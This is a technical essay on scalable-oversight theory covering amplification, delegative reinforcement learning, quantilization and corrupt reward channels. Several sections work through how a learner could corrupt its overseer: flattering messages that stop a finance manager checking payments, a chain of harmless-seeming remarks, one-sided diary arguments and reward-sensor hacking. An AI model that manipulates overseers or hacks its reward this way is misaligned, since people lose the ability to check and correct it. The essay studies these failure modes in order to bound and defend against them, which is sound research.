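Recent experiments with language models show some limits of splitting answers and questions into parts. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) checked 410 claims that a model had split off from longer answers. Only one misstated the original, but another 13, or 3.2%, made no sense without the surrounding text. This is a good result for encyclopedia-style facts, which are probably much easier to separate than the considerations behind a judgment about what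 someone wants. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) reports that dividing up questions doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks, though it helps the model answer that it doesn't know.

Splitting up the evidence also improves judgment less than one might hope. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied four model judges that often declared a claim true or false when the evidence conflicted. Making them set out both sides before deciding corrected 42% to 55% of these mistakes. With one judge, however, this removed 17 overconfident verdicts but added 11 false reports of conflict, so the judge had mostly become more likely to answer "conflicting" regardless of the evidence.

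None of these experiments measured whether a person who sees only small pieces is harder to corrupt. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes it as an open question which tasks people can usefully divide and how to preserve the purpose of oversight when they do. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* also treats it as uncertain whether amplification or debate can handle the fuzzy tasks involved in judging whether a new AI system is safe. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) does not divide the task. Each expert looks at the whole problem but judges only what falls within their own field, often by ruling an answer out. A heart specialist, for instance, might say only that a patient's illness is not heart disease. This keeps the expert's intuition but exposes the expert to the whole input.

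### Attacks on the group as a whole

An input might sway the group of copies even if no single copy reads enough to be swayed. Eric Langlois won $3,000 of Christiano's prize for this argument. A group that passes messages and follows references can in principle carry out any computation, so an input could act as a program. Each copy would perform a small, innocent step, and together the steps would produce whatever output the attacker wanted.

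Langlois compares this to return-oriented programming, a technique for breaking into computers. The attacker makes the computer run fragments of its existing code in a new order, without adding any code. Systems often turn out to be capable of arbitrary computation even though nobody designed them to be, so he expects the same of any group that can answer general questions. Limiting each copy to a small piece of the input protects that copy, but it can make the group less secure. Saunders adds that the small pieces may make such an attack harder to notice, because no copy sees enough of the input to become suspicious.

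Christiano's note on the award describes this argument as an intuition for why security amplification is probably harder than people might think. He did not rebut it point by point. In a remark added to his original proposal, he concedes that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still finds the basic approach plausible.

Christiano had also considered arguments that are wrong but extremely convincing. Hiding a phrase doesn't help against these, because somebody eventually has to judge whether the conclusion follows. The group can judge this more abstractly, by asking whether "conclusion [x]" follows from "premises [a] and [b]" and leaving the details to other copies. But there might be an argument that no amount of amplification would stop, because it convinces the overseer and still looks convincing when they review how they were convinced, and at every further level of review.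 Christiano finds it hard to think of a plausible example, and he isn't sure that such an argument would deserve to be called misleading. Obfuscated arguments are a separate danger, as in debate, because the copies may pass along a long chain of reasoning whose error none of them can find.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, disputes that a group inherits the good intentions of its members. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he calls the proposed group a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following written rules. If the messages come from a restaurant, Yudkowsky remarks, the person can't express their own taste in food. Likewise, he argues, kind people who each work for one day on a fragment of a problem can't make sure that the result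 is good if none of them understands it. His example is Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that has no everyday analogy. Helpers who start the day knowing only arithmetic might learn algebra by the evening, but he doesn't see how they could invent this method without blindly operating a larger intelligence.

Yudkowsky expects trouble especially if training rewards the system for getting the members' approval. A system much smarter than the members would find ways to make them approve, because people "are not secure systems".

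Christiano agrees that a group of well-meaning people can carry out a harmful plan without knowing it. He argues that such harm comes from particular kinds of optimization, so designers should start with weak agents that do no such optimization and combine them in ways that don't introduce it. This requires care even when nobody is attacking. Suppose one copy answers "What does the user want?" and another answers "What behaviour is best according to those values?" Answering the second question means treating a rough guess about the user as the whole truth, and a system that pursues that guess hard enough may resist correction, even though both questions sound harmless. Christiano would instead ask what to do *given* that this is the best guess, which leaves room to check with the user.

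Christiano thinks that he and Yudkowsky disagree about whether people can break hard thinking into smaller parts, and he hopes to settle the question by experiment on simple tasks. Such experiments could show whether dividing a task works, but success on harmless tasks would be little evidence that the method withstands inputs designed to exploit the division. One partial answer is to limit what can influence the final decision. In the protocol of *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, acceptance of a claim depends only on the checks it has passed, so persuasive text between the checks does not affect the decision. This helps only where somebody can design checks that false claims rarely pass.

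### How exact the imitation has to be

Yudkowsky finds imitation the most promising part of amplification, because a perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would be exactly as trustworthy as that person. But nobody expects the imitation to be perfect, so he asks how quickly the safety disappears as it gets worse. Christiano agrees that he can't rely on perfect imitation, and hopes that a smarter overseer with insight into the assistant's workings can catch harmful behaviour that the imitation introduces.

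Kosoy has outlined a variant of amplification that makes Yudkowsky's question mathematical. The learner's only actions are predictions of what it will observe, which people can read and use. A researcher might, for example, read a prediction of the notes she would write over the next *n* days, and continue from there. The learner never sees a reward and doesn't know what people value, but Kosoy makes two assumptions about that value:

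- If the learner always leaves its prediction blank, the expected value is at least some constant.
- Suppose that a certain way of making predictions leads to expected value *u*. If the learner's predictions are accurate samples of the next *n* steps of that process, the expected value is at least *F*(*u*, *n*).

The function *F*(*u*, *n*) is no greater than *u* when *u* is low and greater than *u* when *u* is high, because seeing good work in advance helps people do better work, while seeing confused work may add to the confusion. In a made-up example where *F*(*u*, *n*) = 1.5*u* − 20 for some fixed *n*, the turning point is 40. If people achieve 50 without any predictions, successive rounds guarantee at least 55, 62.5 and 73.75. If they achieve only 30, the guaranteed value falls to 25 and then to 17.5. The value people achieve without predictions therefore has to be above the turning point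 for repeated rounds to raise the guarantee. Kosoy also suggests that a round of *n* steps followed by one of *m* steps should be worth about as much as a single round of *nm* steps.

This setting covers what Kosoy calls "corrupting" predictions, which do damage just by being seen. An ordinary forecaster aims only at accuracy, so a forecast that leads its reader to make it come true counts as a success. In Kosoy's variant, a prediction is an action, and its value includes whatever happens after someone reads it. If it harms the reader's judgment, its value falls and the learner's regret rises. Kosoy's goal is to prove that regret stays low, which would limit the total damage from such predictions without anyone having to define manipulation. The second assumption also presupposes that accurate predictions of a good process do not corrupt the people who read them.

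She expects the resulting bound to be weak without further assumptions, because the penalty for an inaccurate prediction grows with the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the predicted and true probabilities of any one event. This distance does not measure how much a mistake matters. If the researcher would write "the test failed" and the learner always predicts "the test did not pass", the distance is 1, the maximum, although the difference is harmless. But a learner that predicts perfectly except for an attack one time in 1,000 has a distance of only 0.001.

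If we don't know what people value, a proof has to assume that any mistake could be an attack. If each of 1,000 messages has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 63%, and one might be enough to corrupt the reader. Kosoy thinks this reflects a real weakness in at least some versions of amplification, which need extremely faithful imitation to be safe.

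A possible remedy is to measure the distance between texts by their meaning, perhaps by studying how people rewrite a text into an equivalent one. "The test failed" and "the test did not pass" would then be close together. If close texts always have similar effects on value, a learner's small errors of wording do little harm. But that is another assumption about the overseer, and it is false for one who reads "not playing solitaire" without harm in one wording and fails in another.

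## Actions that corrupt the advisor in delegative reinforcement learning

Delegative reinforcement learning treats sending a message that would ruin the advisor's judgment like any other irreversible mistake. The learner avoids such mistakes by working out what the advisor would never do.

### Acting only as the advisor might

In Kosoy's algorithm of 2019, the learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each one describes both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves in it. Time is divided into intervals, and the learner goes through these steps:

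1. At the start of an interval, it picks a hypothesis at random, favouring the more probable ones, and adopts the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis still on the list. If all of them give the advisor some chance of taking that action in this situation, the learner takes it.
3. If even one of them says that the advisor would never take it, the learner delegates.
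4. It updates the probabilities of the hypotheses in light of what happened, including what the advisor did.
5. It removes any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold, η (eta). If it was following that hypothesis, it spends the rest of the interval on actions that pass the check, and delegates when there are none.

The check tests only whether the advisor might take an action, not whether the action is dangerous. This is enough if the advisor never enters a trap.

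Suppose a box has three buttons, A, B and C. One pays a coin, one does nothing and one switches the box off for good. The advisor presses the paying button 30% of the time and the one that does nothing 70% of the time. The learner has six hypotheses, one for each arrangement of the buttons, and picks the one in which A pays, B does nothing and C is fatal. It plans to press A, but A is fatal in two of the six arrangements, so it delegates to the advisor. The advisor presses B and gets no coin. Now either A pays and C is fatal, or C pays and A is fatal. The learner keeps delegating until the advisor presses the paying button, which takes 3.3 more delegations on average. It then presses that button itself and collects a coin every round, while the advisor alone would collect an average of three coins every ten rounds.

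Kosoy calls an advisor *ε-sane* if they never enter a trap and, in every situation, take a best long-term action with probability greater than ε. If the advisor in the example only pressed the useless button, the learner would never find out which of the other two was safe.

The threshold η lets the learner take calculated risks. Without it, a single hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could keep the learner delegating for a very long time. However, the threshold also creates a small chance, less than η times the number of hypotheses, that the learner will remove the true hypothesis.

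### What the bound promises

Kosoy gives a reward *n* rounds in the future a weight of γⁿ, where γ (gamma) is slightly less than 1. The learner's horizon, roughly the number of future rounds that matter, is *h* = 1/(1 − γ). She proves that total regret grows no faster than *h*^(3/4) and that, with high probability, the number of delegations grows no faster than *h*^(1/4). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on total regret becomes 1,000 times larger, so the bound on regret per round falls to a tenth. The bound on delegations becomes only ten times larger.

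The learner delegates only a limited number of times. It does so only when hypotheses with a combined probability of at least η conflict with its plan, so it can expect to learn something from the advisor's action each time. With *N* equally likely hypotheses, its initial uncertainty is ln *N*. Each delegation reduces that uncertainty on average by at least an amount proportional to ηε, so the expected number of delegations is at most about ln *N*/(ηε).

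The bound on regret at most doubles if the advisor becomes 16 times less likely to take the best action, but it grows more than 64-fold if the list of hypotheses becomes 16 times longer. The theorem assumes that the list contains the true hypothesis.

Some restriction on the possibilities is unavoidable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* proves that, in general, an algorithm either constantly asks for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Its positive result covers helpers whose behaviour comes from a class simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues also drop the requirement that the helper be faultless, and ask only that the learner avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the helper does. That can be a low standard over a long period. A helper with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 rounds.

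### Corruption as a trap

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) adds corrupt states, in which neither the advisor nor the reward signal is reliable. The designer needs to make only a small change to the algorithm, replacing the corrupt states in every hypothesis with a single state that gives no reward and has no exit. The learner then avoids corruption as it would any other trap. Regret grows at the same rate as before.

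The advisor has to be sane only in uncorrupted states, but in those states they must also never take an action that could lead to a corrupt state. There must also be a nearly optimal way to act that carries no risk of corruption. Otherwise, avoiding corruption could mean giving up much of the available value. Any two hypotheses that both treat a state as uncorrupted must agree on its reward.

According to MIRI, the same protection covers harmful self-modification. However, Kosoy says that her requirements are unrealistic for people. They assume an advisor who can already avoid every catastrophe, but a main reason to build such a system would be to prevent catastrophes that people can't prevent themselves. She later worked on a variant meant to prevent such catastrophes.

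### When only the advisor knows the reward

So far the learner could see its reward. In delegative *inverse* reinforcement learning (DIRL), only the advisor sees it, and the learner has to infer from the advisor's choices what is worth doing. The advisor therefore has to choose the best action more often than any other. The advisor who presses the useless button 70% of the time would lead the learner to infer that the useless button was the good one.

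Corruption is also more dangerous here, because a corrupted advisor teaches the learner the wrong goal. Kosoy's first model of this required an advisor who acted as if the learner would do its worst from the moment corruption occurred. She thought this was much too strong. Her *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* replaces it with a loss function, *L*, which measures how strongly the advisor avoids an action. *L* can be anything from zero to infinity, and it has to meet three conditions:

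1. In every situation, at least one action has an *L* of zero.
2. The advisor takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(−β*L*). The number β (beta) measures how reliably they avoid actions with a high *L*.
3. Whatever the learner does, the *L* of its actions adds up to at least as much as the value that those actions really lose.

I.e., the advisor may underrate the harm of some actions as long as they have overrated the harm of the actions that came before. To put this *coverage* condition in symbols, let *V*(*h*) be the most value anyone could obtain after a history *h*, and *Q*(*h*, *a*) the most anyone could obtain after *h* if the next action is *a*. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1. The value that the action loses is *V* − *Q*, and the condition is

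E[Σ e^(−*n*/*t*) *L*(*hₙ*, *aₙ*)] ≥ E[Σ e^(−*n*/*t*) (*V*(*hₙ*) − *Q*(*hₙ*, *aₙ*))].

Here E is the expected value, the sums run over all rounds *n*, and *t* is the horizon. The condition must hold for every policy the learner might follow, up to an error that vanishes as *t* grows. The right-hand side is the learner's regret. The learner can't observe its regret because it doesn't see the reward, but it can estimate *L* by watching the advisor. If it keeps the total *L* of its actions low, coverage ensures that its regret is low too.

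The theorem says that a learner can then come arbitrarily close to the best possible value as the horizon grows, provided that β grows faster than *t*^(2/3). That exponent comes from balancing two kinds of loss:

- The learner acts alone whenever some action has an expected *L* below 1/(β*t*^(1/3)). Over about *t* rounds, this costs at most about *t*^(2/3)/β.
- It delegates in at most about *t*^(2/3) rounds. Each delegation costs on the order of 1/β, because the advisor rarely takes actions with a high *L*. This again comes to about *t*^(2/3)/β.

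Both losses vanish only if β grows faster than *t*^(2/3), which is a mild requirement for small mistakes but a severe one for large ones. With a horizon of a million rounds, *t*^(2/3) is 10,000, so suppose β is 15,000. An action that wastes one round can then be 98.5% as likely as the best action, but one that throws away half of all future value can be only e^(−7,500) times as likely, which is effectively never. It is hard to see why a person's chance of a fatal mistake would shrink this fast just because the system plans further ahead.

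### A flattering message

Because coverage compares totals, *L* can be badly wrong in a corrupt state as long as it was high enough on the path to that state. In the simplest case, *L* is infinite for the corrupting action, meaning that the advisor would never take it. The advisor can then behave in any way after it is corrupted.

Suppose a learner handles one payment request a day for a company, and half the requests are fraudulent. Its advisor is the finance manager. The learner can approve a request, reject it, delegate the decision to her, or use the day to send her a flattering message. If it sends the message, she comes to trust the system completely and approves everything from then on. The learner doesn't observe any reward, so it could take her approvals as evidence that the company wants to pay every request.

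With a horizon of 100 days, one wrong decision loses about 0.01 of the total value. Sending the message loses the same amount because it wastes a day. It doesn't reduce the value obtainable afterwards, because a learner that knew what the company wanted could still reject the fraudulent requests. Flattering the manager is therefore no worse than getting one payment wrong, if judged by *V* − *Q* alone.

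After the message, though, the manager approves fraudulent requests without hesitation. These approvals have an *L* of zero, although each one really loses 0.01. A learner that copies her loses about 0.5 over the rest of the horizon, none of which appears in *L*. To account for this loss, the message's own *L* must be about 0.505 instead of 0.01.

If β is 50, the manager would then be about 90 billion times less likely to send such a message than to take her favourite action. But a wrong decision with an *L* of 0.01 would be 61% as likely as the right one, so she could get 38% of payments wrong and still meet the condition. The model therefore allows an advisor who is quite bad at her job, provided she almost never takes an action that would corrupt her.

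The example also shows that the advisor's chance of starting the corruption can be above zero, as long as it is extremely small. The value lost after corruption can never exceed 1, so a finite *L* is always enough to cover it.

If all of a learner's hypotheses give a friendly message a high *L*, the learner won't send it. If they disagree about whether the message is harmless or corrupting, the learner can delegate to the manager and see whether she sends it. The result depends on whether she would send herself a message that stops her from checking payments. She is unlikely to do so knowingly, but she might well have the system send her a weekly summary that lists its successes first, and a year of such summaries could also stop her from checking. Coverage would then fail, and the theorem's guarantee would not apply.

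### Partial corruption

Flattery may make the manager somewhat less careful instead of useless. *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* allows for this with a number δ (delta), the most that *L* can fall below the real loss in a corrupt state. *L* is at least *V* − *Q* before corruption, but afterwards it is only guaranteed to be at least *V* − *Q* − δ.

How strongly the advisor has to avoid partial corruption follows from the coverage condition. Let *m* be the last round before corruption sets in, so that the learner's action in round *m* brings it about. From round *m* + 1 onwards, *L* can fall short by δ in every round. The discounted shortfalls add up to at most

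δe^(−(*m*+1)/*t*) + δe^(−(*m*+2)/*t*) + … = δe^(−(*m*+1)/*t*)/(1 − e^(−1/*t*)).

The surplus from the rounds up to and including *m* has to cover this:

Σ e^(−*n*/*t*) [*L*(*hₙ*, *aₙ*) − (*V*(*hₙ*) − *Q*(*hₙ*, *aₙ*))] ≥ δe^(−(*m*+1)/*t*)/(1 − e^(−1/*t*)),

where the sum runs from *n* = 0 to *m*. Kosoy's post has *L* − *V* − *Q* in the square brackets, which must be a sign error. A perfect action has *L* = 0 and *V* = *Q*, so it should add nothing to the surplus and take nothing away. In the posted version, it would reduce the surplus by 2*V*.

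The advisor does not have to be as averse to milder corruption. Suppose the flattered manager still avoids wrong approvals, but treats each as a loss of 0.008 instead of 0.01. Then δ is 0.002, and the shortfall over the 100-day horizon is at most about 0.2. The message's *L* now has to be only about 0.21. With β at 50, the manager may be only 34,000 times less likely to send the message than to take her favourite action, compared with 90 billion times when the corruption was complete.

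The surplus can also build up over several rounds, so the model can represent a gradual slide. Suppose the manager becomes careless after ten small steps, none of which loses any value by itself. Each step could have an *L* of 0.02, and she would take it 37% as often as her favourite action. Only the full sequence of ten has to be very unlikely. But she still has to be somewhat averse to each step when she takes it, whereas people often become careless through steps that seem attractive at the time.

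### Ignorance, malice and unexplored states

Rohin Shah discussed the 2019 paper in *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety* (2019), an issue of his Alignment Newsletter. He thought traps were a good way to formalize irreversible mistakes, but that a human advisor would meet neither of the two requirements for sanity. He expected Kosoy to work towards more realistic requirements. He also considered it extremely unlikely that an AI system would cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident, and was much more worried about a system that deliberately works against people.

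Kosoy replied that we can describe most deliberate harm as ignorance. For example, a learner that deliberately hacks its own reward channel does so because it doesn't know that the reward means nothing afterward. If some of its hypotheses allow for that possibility, the learner delegates to the advisor, who doesn't hack the channel.

She applied the same reasoning to *malign hypotheses*. A hypothesis on the learner's list might describe a scheming agent that predicts everything correctly until a critical moment, then makes a false prediction that lures the learner into a catastrophe. Because other hypotheses predict something different at that moment, the learner delegates to the advisor, sees what the advisor does, and lowers the probability of the malign hypothesis. This works only if a better hypothesis is still on the list and the advisor can recognize the right action at the critical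 moment.

Shah objected that it isn't much progress if the system is safe only because the advisor never explores states where reward hacking could occur. Kosoy accepted that her algorithm deals with corruption by keeping the learner out of such states, and asked whether it should explore a state in which someone's brain has been scrambled so that they give high rewards. Shah agreed that it shouldn't, but thought the harder part was finding the right set of hypotheses. Kosoy answered that any system able to cause or prevent a global catastrophe already needs sophisticated models of the world, including people, so modelling the advisor adds little difficulty. Shah still expected many more hypotheses to fit capable behaviour than behaviour that is both capable and safe.

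Kosoy is clearly right that the learner should not scramble the advisor's brain. But a rule against actions the advisor would never take also excludes some good ones. She describes the learner as emulating an improved advisor who always acts as the real one would on their best day. That would be very useful in a finance department, but it may not be enough for a problem that no advisor could solve even on their best day.

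Kosoy guessed that Shah might be objecting that real corruption is a matter of degree, and that an advisor avoids most but not all of it. Shah answered that this was closer to his objection but not exactly it. Kosoy conceded that her model was extremely simplified in this respect but still considered it progress. Besides the model of partial corruption, she hopes to borrow from quantilization by limiting how far the learner's behaviour departs from the advisor's, so that a low rate of corruption stays low.

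### Plans the advisor does not understand

Shah also asked about a learner that builds a complicated gadget to make paperclips. The advisor doesn't realize that the gadget is a self-replicating robot that will turn everything it can reach into paperclips. Another critic similarly argued that someone who acts sensibly by themselves may not do so when they take over the construction of a half-built nuclear reactor that they don't understand.

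The reactor example threatens the basis of the proof, because the learner infers what is safe from what the advisor does. If the advisor turns a valve without knowing what it is for, the learner concludes that turning it is safe. Kosoy agreed that this was a problem. She noted that even if the learner behaved exactly as the advisor would, its reasoning would be hidden, and the advisor couldn't take over and continue with the same plan.

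Her proposed remedy is a *diary* in which the advisor writes down their reasoning as they work. The diary is part of the environment, so writing in it is an action like any other. If the advisor would never build a reactor without first reading an explanation of how it works, the learner has to follow that example and write an explanation that the advisor understands and finds convincing before it builds anything. The critic observed that this amounts to requiring the system to be transparent. Kosoy agreed, but thought it an advantage that transparency would follow from the rules of delegation and not need a separate technique. She had not worked the idea out formally.

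The diary also gives the learner a new way to manipulate the advisor, by writing to them. Kosoy suggested assuming that diary entries have no side effects on the world, but the flattering message to the finance manager would break that assumption if the learner wrote it in the diary. The manager's remaining protection is the rule that the learner writes only what she might have written herself. This excludes tricks that would never occur to her, but it doesn't stop the learner from choosing among her own arguments. It could, as Kosoy pointed out, write down every argument the advisor might think of for a plan and leave out every argument against it. Kosoy therefore considers the defence insufficient and hopes to strengthen it with a method based on debate.

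## Quantilization and the manipulation already present in human behaviour

A learner that takes only actions its advisor might take can still pick the most manipulative of them every time. Jessica Taylor's proposal, quantilization, limits how often it can do this by capping each action's probability at a fixed multiple of its probability in the base distribution of human behaviour. The overseer's protection therefore depends on how often people manipulate one another.

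### The bound and its proof

Suppose a system has to reply to an overseer, and let *D*(*a*) be the probability that a person would give reply *a*. A *q*-quantilizer ranks the replies by estimated value, such as how strongly the overseer is likely to approve. It then picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to *D*(*a*).

The probabilities of the selected replies add up to *q*, so the quantilizer divides each by *q* to make them add up to 1. A selected reply then has probability *D*(*a*)/*q*. A reply at the cut-off that fits only partly into the top fraction has a lower probability, and every reply below the cut-off has probability zero. The quantilizer's probability of giving reply *a*, written *Q*(*a*), therefore satisfies *Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q* for every reply.

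Now let *H*(*a*) be the harm that a reply does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by *H*(*a*) and adding up over all replies gives

Σ *Q*(*a*)*H*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*)*H*(*a*).

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times the expected harm of a human reply. Designers only have to know that human replies do little harm on average, so they don't have to define manipulation or know which replies are manipulative.

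Suppose a person is equally likely to give any of 1,000 replies, and the only manipulative one has the highest score. The person gives that reply 0.1% of the time, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 gives it 1% of the time, and a system that maximizes the score always gives it.

According to MIRI, Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit on harm achieves a higher estimated value. If a method makes some reply 50 times as likely as it is among people, it could do 50 times as much harm as they do, because that reply might be the only harmful one. If no reply may be more than ten times as likely as it is among people, a method does best by making the top-ranked replies exactly ten times as likely, as a 0.1-quantilizer does.

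Training language models on human approval usually also keeps the model close to a base model, but it does so by penalizing an average. This average, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the mean logarithm of how much more likely the model's outputs are than they were under the base model. In the example, the quantilizer's divergence from human behaviour is ln 10, or about 2.3. Another system could have the same divergence and give the manipulative reply 43% of the time, if the other 999 replies stayed equally likely.

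### Manipulation in the base distribution

People flatter, frame things selectively and mislead one another, so it is optimistic to assume that only one human reply in 1,000 is manipulative. The table shows how often a 0.1-quantilizer manipulates when manipulative replies are more common.

| Manipulative replies out of 1,000 | Person | Quantilizer, if manipulation doesn't affect the score | Quantilizer, if manipulative replies score highest |
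|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% on average | 1% |
| 50 | 5% | 5% on average | 50% |
| 100 | 10% | 10% on average | 100% |

If the score is the overseer's approval, the quantilizer's rate of manipulation probably falls between the last two columns, because flattery and one-sided framing tend to raise approval. For example, if manipulative replies are twice as likely as the average reply to reach the top tenth, a rate of 5% among people becomes 10% for the quantilizer. The bound holds in every row, but it rules nothing out once the human rate reaches *q*.

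If designers choose a larger *q*, such as 0.5, a human manipulation rate of 5% becomes at most 10%, but the quantilizer then discards only the worse half of what people would say. To get an answer that people would find only once in a million attempts, designers need a *q* close to one in a million, and the bound then places no limit on any kind of manipulation more common than that among people.

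The benefit also grows slowly as *q* shrinks. A simple approximation to a quantilizer samples *N* replies and keeps the one with the highest score. No reply becomes more than *N* times as likely, because the system can only choose from the replies it has drawn. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) calculates the most that any way of choosing among *N* samples can achieve if their true quality follows a bell curve. On average, the best of 10 replies is about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of 1,000 is about 3.2 standard deviations better. Going from 10 samples to 1,000 therefore roughly doubles the possible benefit but raises the limit on harm 100-fold.

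Removing manipulative replies from the base distribution would help, but designers would first have to recognize them. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that finding all of *K* kinds of bad output takes on the order of *K* log *K* labelled samples, even if every sample comes from the bad outputs. With 1,000 equally common kinds of manipulation, seeing each kind at least once would take about 7,500 manipulative examples on average.

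It is also unclear how to get a suitable base distribution. A very accurate model of one person might predict a single reply with near certainty, which would leave the quantilizer nothing to choose from. In a reply to a reader of its newsletter, the research organization Forethought says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### Hidden benefits

The bound covers harm but not the loss of benefits that the score leaves out. Suppose half of human replies are blunt. They score badly but keep the overseer alert, which is worth +1. The other half are flattering, score well and make her less careful, which is worth −1. A system that copies people does no damage on average, because these unscored effects cancel out. A 0.1-quantilizer gives only flattering replies, so it loses 1 every time.

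Carey shows that if a hidden benefit can be worth at most *c*, the guaranteed performance falls by up to (1/*q* − 1)*c*, or 9*c* for a 0.1-quantilizer. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, quantilization guarantees nothing, and only copying the base distribution provides a guarantee. Under Carey's analysis, designers must show by example whatever they leave out of the score, but human conversation is a poor example of how to avoid flattery.

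Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks with misleading scores. In one, a car that was supposed to reach a finishing line earned points for being further to the right. The optimizer stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished. Quantilizers did better than optimizers on all three tasks, but somewhat worse than imitation of people on two of them, including a pinball game that was the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. These results support the idea that weaker optimization reduces cheating, but they don't show that quantilization is usually better than copying people.

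### Replies that build on one another

Over a long conversation, small risks add up, as they do in iterated amplification. But if each reply causes harm separately, the total expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is still at most ten times the total from a person.

The limit is much weaker if the harm comes from a series of replies. Suppose five remarks in a row would persuade an overseer to stop checking the system's work. Each remark is harmless by itself, and a person would make it 10% of the time after the previous one, so a person would make all five only once in 100,000 conversations. But if each remark is at the top of the ranking when its turn comes, a system that always picks from the top tenth is certain to make all five. In general, the system can be up to (1/*q*)^*T* times as likely as a person to produce a given series of *T* replies.

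MIRI lists poor behaviour in repeated games among the weaknesses Taylor found. One remedy is to rank whole conversations instead of single replies. A 0.1-quantilizer would then make the five remarks in at most one in 10,000 conversations. But it could make a whole conversation at most ten times as likely as it is among people. If it spread this increase evenly over 100 replies, each reply it favoured could be only about 2.3% more likely than it is among people, so the system would hardly differ from an imitator.

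### Limiting the time spent in each state

Kosoy's *quantilal* control limits how often the system brings about each situation, rather than how likely each series of actions is. It applies to *Markov decision processes*, models in which a system moves between states and the next state depends only on the current state and action. The score may overrate some states, and the designers don't know which. But they have a reference policy, such as human behaviour, and can bound η, the average amount by which the score overrates the states that policy leads to.

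Let *Z*(*s*) be the share of time that the system spends in state *s*, with later time counting for less, and let *Z*₀(*s*) be the share under the reference policy. A quantilal policy maximizes

average score − η × (the largest value of *Z*(*s*)/*Z*₀(*s*) over all states).

The largest ratio appears because all of the overrating might be in a single state *s*. To average η under the reference policy, the overrating in that state would have to be η/*Z*₀(*s*). The system spends a share *Z*(*s*) of its time there, so its score would be too high by η × *Z*(*s*)/*Z*₀(*s*) on average. This error is largest if *s* is the state whose share of time has grown by the largest factor compared with the reference policy.

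Suppose an overseer is either in an ordinary state, where the score is 0.6, or flattered, where the score is 1 but the true value is 0. Human colleagues flatter her 1% of the time, so η is 0.01. Each additional percentage point of flattery raises the average score by 0.004, but it also raises the ratio by 1, which adds 0.01 to the penalty. The policy therefore flatters her no more than people do. If the designers underestimate the overrating and set η to 0.003, each extra point adds only 0.003 to the penalty, less than the 0.004 it adds to the score, so the policy keeps her flattered all the time.

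The number of remarks it takes to reach a state doesn't matter. In the conversation with five remarks, the state in which the overseer stops checking would become 100,000 times as common, and the penalty would reflect this, but only if the model includes that state. If the model records whether she approved each request but not whether she still checks them, the harm may not show up in any of the ratios.

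Kosoy first showed that an algorithm can find a nearly quantilal policy in polynomial time. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) extends this to an exact solution. Both methods assume that the system already knows how its actions change the state. Kosoy hopes to combine quantilization with delegative reinforcement learning, with the advisor's behaviour as the reference policy. This would allow the advisor to fall into traps occasionally, but the guarantee would compare the learner with a quantilal policy instead of the best possible one, and it would get weaker the more often the advisor falls into traps.

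### When the user reports on success

Kosoy has also discussed a system that quantilizes over its user's own policy. It ranks the plans the user might follow by how likely the user will think success is after carrying them out. But some plans corrupt the user in the process. A user who has come to trust a bad plan completely may report that success is certain, which puts that plan at the top of the ranking.

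If users acting alone would corrupt their own judgment with probability ε, the system corrupts it with probability at most ε/*q*. For example, if ε is 1 in 10,000 and *q* is 0.01, the risk is at most 1%. Asked whether the top fraction should contain more than twice as many plans as are likely to be corrupted, Kosoy answered that it should probably be much more than twice. At exactly twice, the system could choose a corrupting plan half the time. The actual risk may be close to the bound here, because corruption itself produces the high scores.

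The questioner also worried that the system could do only what its user would do. Kosoy accepts this limitation for the sake of safety. She uses quantilization to show that a strategy with the required safety exists, not as a proposed design for the system. A system might find better strategies by assuming more about the user, such as that they act more or less rationally.

### When the reward is corrupt

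*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models the same difficulty more generally. In a *corrupt reward Markov decision process*, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the learner observes. For example, a house robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. A supervisor the system has deceived can also give a corrupt reward.

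Their first result is that no learner can do well if every kind of corruption is possible. Every environment has a mirror image in which a true reward of *r* becomes 1 − *r*, but the corruption function keeps the observed rewards the same. The learner therefore behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two environments add up to 1 per round, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. As in the example of the two boxes with a fatal button, its worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

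Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that only a few states are corrupt, that high rewards are common, and that the learner can reach any state and stay there. Even then, a learner may do almost as badly as possible, even if it treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. It settles on the state that looks best, which may be corrupt.

Choosing at random among states with high observed reward avoids this. Suppose one of 1,000 states is corrupt, and high rewards are common enough that at least 32 states have an observed reward of 0.968 or more. A learner that picks one of these at random has at most about a 3% chance of picking the corrupt one, so its expected true reward is at least about 0.94. In general, if *k* of *n* states are corrupt, the best reward threshold limits average regret to 1 − (1 − √(*k*/*n*))². The bound is much weaker if the learner has to travel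 between good states instead of staying in one.

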